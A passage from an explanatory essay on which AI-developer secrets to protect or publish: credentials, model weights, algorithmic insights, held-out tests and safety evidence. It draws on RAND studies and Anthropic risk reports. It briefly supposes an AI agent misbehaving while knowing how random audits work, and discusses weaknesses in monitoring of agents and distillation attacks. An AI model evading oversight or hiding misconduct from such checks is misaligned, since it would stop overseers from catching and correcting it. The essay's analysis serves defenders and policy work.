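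The secret was as brittle as any in the inventory, and a competent team using AI could find it overnight after hearing only a rumour that it existed. Yet Whittaker reports that the feared wave of mass hacking was largely averted. The fix was nearly ready when the news leaked, and the PHP team then announced that it might release the fix early if details of the flaws became public. Most of the preparation, including the firewall rules, was useful whether or not the flaws stayed secret.

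Anyone who runs a coordinated disclosure should therefore plan for a leak from the first day. Telling fewer people would make a leak less likely, but it would leave more users without a fix on release day. Shortening the wait before release also reduces the risk, without leaving those users out, as long as the fix is ready. Once a server has the fix, attackers can no longer use the flaw against it, much as a stolen key is useless for new messages after the key is changed. But each owner has to install the fix, and Arghire notes that many servers still run outdated versions of PHP.

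## Applying the principle to companies that build advanced AI

A company that builds advanced AI has ordinary secrets, such as passwords, and several unusual ones. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. The company also keeps some test questions out of the training data to measure what a model can really do, and it collects evidence about the safety of its models and safeguards.

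The table applies the earlier inventory questions to these five items and adds what would be gained by publishing each one. The entries are rough judgements about a typical leading developer, not figures from a source.

| Item | Does security depend on its secrecy? | Who holds it? | Can the company replace it? | What would publication gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access credentials | Yes | Thousands of users and programs, each with their own | Yes, within hours | Nothing |
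| Model weights | Yes, if the model could do serious harm without its safeguards | A few people who can copy the file | No | Outsiders could study and adapt the model |
| Algorithmic insights | Partly, though the company's commercial lead depends on it more | Dozens to thousands of employees | No, but they lose value as others catch up | Faster research everywhere, including at rivals |
| Held-out test questions | The accuracy of the test does | A small team and some outside testers | Yes, by writing new ones | Outsiders could check the questions, but models could learn the answers |
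| Evidence about safety | Mostly not, except for weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Safety staff and a few reviewers | No need, except to fix the weaknesses | Outsiders could find mistakes, and other developers could avoid them |

Credentials are the easiest secrets to deal with. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the company's account. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Cal.com could not get. Detection was slow, as it was with Microsoft's signing key, but Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning about the access. If they had copied the model's weights,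 they could have gone on using it indefinitely.

### Model weights

The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to stop weights being stolen. It focused on weights because they combine the computing, data and know-how that make a model expensive to develop. The computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the weights would pay only to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per 750 words, and could bypass the maker's restrictions and monitoring.

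Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets. Customers and most employees only need to send the model questions and read its answers, so very few people need to be able to copy the weights.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. RAND cites this as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it couldn't delete copies on private computers. The leak is poor evidence of how much harm a stolen model would do today, because LLaMA was far less capable than current models and Meta itself later gave away models better than LLaMA.

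RAND's study defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
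| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are based on expert judgement about which defences would be enough. Even for level 5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

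*Closing the AI Security Gap*, published in 2026 by the newsletter Attack Surface AI, put the leading companies at roughly level 3. Anthropic's August report suggests that this may be slightly too high. According to rud.is, the company designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with advanced methods. Level 3 is supposed to cover insiders. Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet stop the attackers it had excluded. Yet its own policy recommends level 4 for the industry, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

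Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. Developers keep adding data centres, some with weaker security than others, and attackers' methods are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as companies close off other ways to copy a model.

### Copying a model through its answers

One of those other ways is distillation. A developer sends a model many questions, records the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Keeping the weights secret does not stop a rival from doing the same through customer accounts.

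In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) again named DeepSeek and Moonshot among the labs the company accused of copying its models. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful even with about 10,000 transcripts, if they make the copying model substantially better at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology.

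Anthropic's main defence is to hide some of what the model writes. Users see a summary of Claude's reasoning, and for Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases many of the remarks Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested this by training other models on transcripts from its products. With the defences in place, those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company called the defences "not yet highly robust". Because of them, honest users also see less of how the model reached its answer.

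A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, so the weights are still worth protecting. But a developer that sells access to a model can't treat the model's abilities as secret the way it treats the weights.

### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of model weights, reports that better algorithms halved the computing a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms are two years behind needs eight times as much computing for the same result. Stolen insights could close the gap if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

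A technical secret may be a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, or a trick that someone can explain in a few sentences. The trick can be just as valuable, and it is very hard to guard. The basic idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in a casual conversation.

The RAND team reviewed published work and held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. They rated which attackers could use each method of stealing insights and how well defenders could counter it. The team compared the two ratings to find defences that were too weak or unnecessarily strong. It then produced a list of 44 attack vectors, or ways to get at the secrets, and five levels of protection that match the levels for weights.

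Most of the 44 methods also apply to weights. The team added six that matter especially for insights, including drawing employees out in conversation, hiring people who have left and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts were most concerned about human sources, including bribed employees, spies who apply for jobs and researchers who say too much at a conference. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. These are the opinions of twenty people and do not show how often each kind of leak happens.

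The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, dividing information so that each person or machine holds only what it needs. Suppose 1,000 employees know all of a company's insights and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 63 percent, and any leak could reveal everything. If the company splits the insights among ten groups of 100, the chance that somebody leaks is still about 63 percent, but each leaker can give away only a tenth of the total.

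At level 2, compartmentalization means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may know what, and level 4 separates the groups' data with encryption. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups or work on the insights remotely, and staff might face travel restrictions and even have to live on site. These restrictions are a serious drawback in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. The experts agreed that insights need compartmentalization, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity.

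A leak can happen without an attacker. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Ars Technica attributed the leak to an exposed map file, which programmers use to translate a program's compressed code back into the original. The leak did not include any model weights, but it showed how Anthropic had built the software around the model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count as an algorithmic insight. Anthropic could correct the release but could not recall the copies. The loss was probably smaller than it looked, because every customer already had the compressed program and could have worked out much of its design.

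### What to lock down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American companies should guard both their models' weights and their research insights against China. He wanted them to start with the insights because stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, while companies were already discovering the techniques that would produce far more powerful models. He thought those techniques could help as much as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

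Aschenbrenner admitted that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but thought only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough, few enough for companies to vet and monitor. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security slows research. He argued that the United States would be better off if every American lab worked at 90 percent of its speed and kept its discoveries than if every lab worked at full speed and China stole everything. That is true, but whether security is worth the slowdown depends on how much leaks now. If half of all discoveries leak, security that slows research by 10 percent increases the American lead only if it cuts the leaks to below about 44 percent of discoveries. If less than 10 percent leak, even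 perfect security would reduce the lead. Aschenbrenner believed that nearly everything was leaking, but no public data exists to check this.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, reached a different conclusion in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). He expected that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can carry them in their heads and pass them on in a sentence or two. Some of the strictest measures could also backfire. For example, many key researchers are not American citizens, so a company that required security clearances would lose them. He would protect some insights for a while but put the most effort into protecting model weights.

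Brundage's argument depends partly on the size of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the data centre limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, sending the whole file would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic's controls include such a limit and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

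Brundage also compares weights to the private keys that secure the internet, which companies manage to protect although billions of people depend on them. The comparison works for access, because very few people need to handle either one directly, but not for recovery from theft. Replacing a root certificate authority's key is slow and expensive but possible, whereas a developer can't make a stolen model stop working.

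In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett doubts that anyone can contain model weights for long. He compares them to the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under strict legal terms. People ignored the terms and copied the code. By about 1995 the free system Linux had become a credible replacement, and keeping the Unix code secret no longer mattered much. Muffett expects companies that share their work and keep innovating to beat those that rely on control.

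The history of Unix is a better guide to LLaMA than to a model that stays on its maker's servers, because AT&T and Meta both shared their secrets with many outsiders. Muffett's point about replacement is stronger. According to rud.is in August 2026, the freely available GLM 5.3 was already as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. Even if that overrates GLM, secrecy probably keeps a developer ahead for months, not decades. Those months can still be valuable. Anthropic used the delay before wider release to let software makers find and fix flaws, much as coordinated disclosure does.

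Schneier's guideline fits Brundage's position best. Weights are one secret kept in a few places, and a company can protect them strongly without controlling what its researchers say to each other. The company should protect insights with lighter measures, such as sharing them only with the teams that need them, and plan on losing its lead in them.

### Test questions and evidence about safety

A model trained on a test's answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Keeping questions private helps prevent this, but the company also has to keep them out of its own training data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic failed to keep transcripts of a published safety experiment out of its training data. The company had added a marker meant to stop developers from training on the transcripts, but some websites had already copied them,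 and its own filters were misconfigured for several generations of models. Anthropic now suspects that every production model with knowledge from after December 2024 was trained on some of the transcripts.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, see a similar problem with any published measure of success, because people start to aim for the measure instead of what it is meant to track. They know of no good parallel in computer security. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and old questions, keep the current questions private, and let outside testers write some of their own.

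The 2025 paper argues that AI developers should learn from computer security, where companies used to threaten people who reported flaws and now often pay them. Many AI companies' terms of use still forbid or discourage research into flaws. Hall and colleagues also want developers to state precisely what their safeguards do not protect against, as Anthropic did when it said that its security for model weights does not cover attacks by states.

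The paper does not call for publishing everything. Training data may contain private information, and it can be unclear whether the developer, the owners of the data or the people it describes should hear about a flaw first. Hall and colleagues respond to the objection that openness would destroy the incentive to innovate by saying that openness does not seem to have crippled the security industry.

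Evidence about safety meets both of Schneier's conditions for publishing. Academics, government institutes and other companies can criticise it, and every developer needs to avoid the same mistakes. For example, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months a setting had turned off its biology blocking filters in work by about 50,000 outside contractors. It had also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. Other developers can now check their own systems for a similar fault.

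Schneier applied his ideas to AI in April 2026 in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security written with the computer security researcher David Lie. The essay accepts Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, but objects to how little the public learned about the model. Anthropic reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with 89 percent of its severity ratings, but did not report how often it raised false alarms. The 89 percent figure could be the same whether the model raised 50 false alarms for every 200 real flaws, which a small team could sort through, or 5,000, which would overwhelm that team.

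Lie and Schneier ask for mandatory publication of overall performance figures, independent audits, and funded access for academics and civil society. The first two would give an attacker very little help. Wider access is riskier because each new user has credentials that someone could steal, as the contractors' case showed. Anthropic itself supports some mandatory disclosure. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says developers should publish summaries of their safety tests and a risk report at least every six months.

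Developers also have reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse when it redacted parts of a risk report in February 2026. In its August report, it withheld the details of some weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents, to keep them out of search engines and the data that future models learn from. Withholding details is reasonable while the company is still fixing a weakness. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason, because a company can also use it to hide embarrassing facts. The August report lists ten protections for model weights and redacts caveats about six without identifying which six, so readers can't tell how far to trust any of the ten.

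One solution is to show the redacted material to outside reviewers who can publish their conclusions. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that examples withheld from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company should judge each safeguard as if attackers knew its design, however much it publishes. If a safeguard works only while nobody knows about a certain weakness, the company should add that weakness to the inventory and set a date for fixing it. Random checks can still work after their design is published. If reviewers examine a random quarter of an AI agent's actions and recognise misconduct when they see it, an agent that misbehaves ten times has about a 94 percent chance of being caught, even if it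 knows how the checks work. If they examine only one action in 500, the chance is about 2 percent, and keeping the rate secret does not make the checks more thorough.
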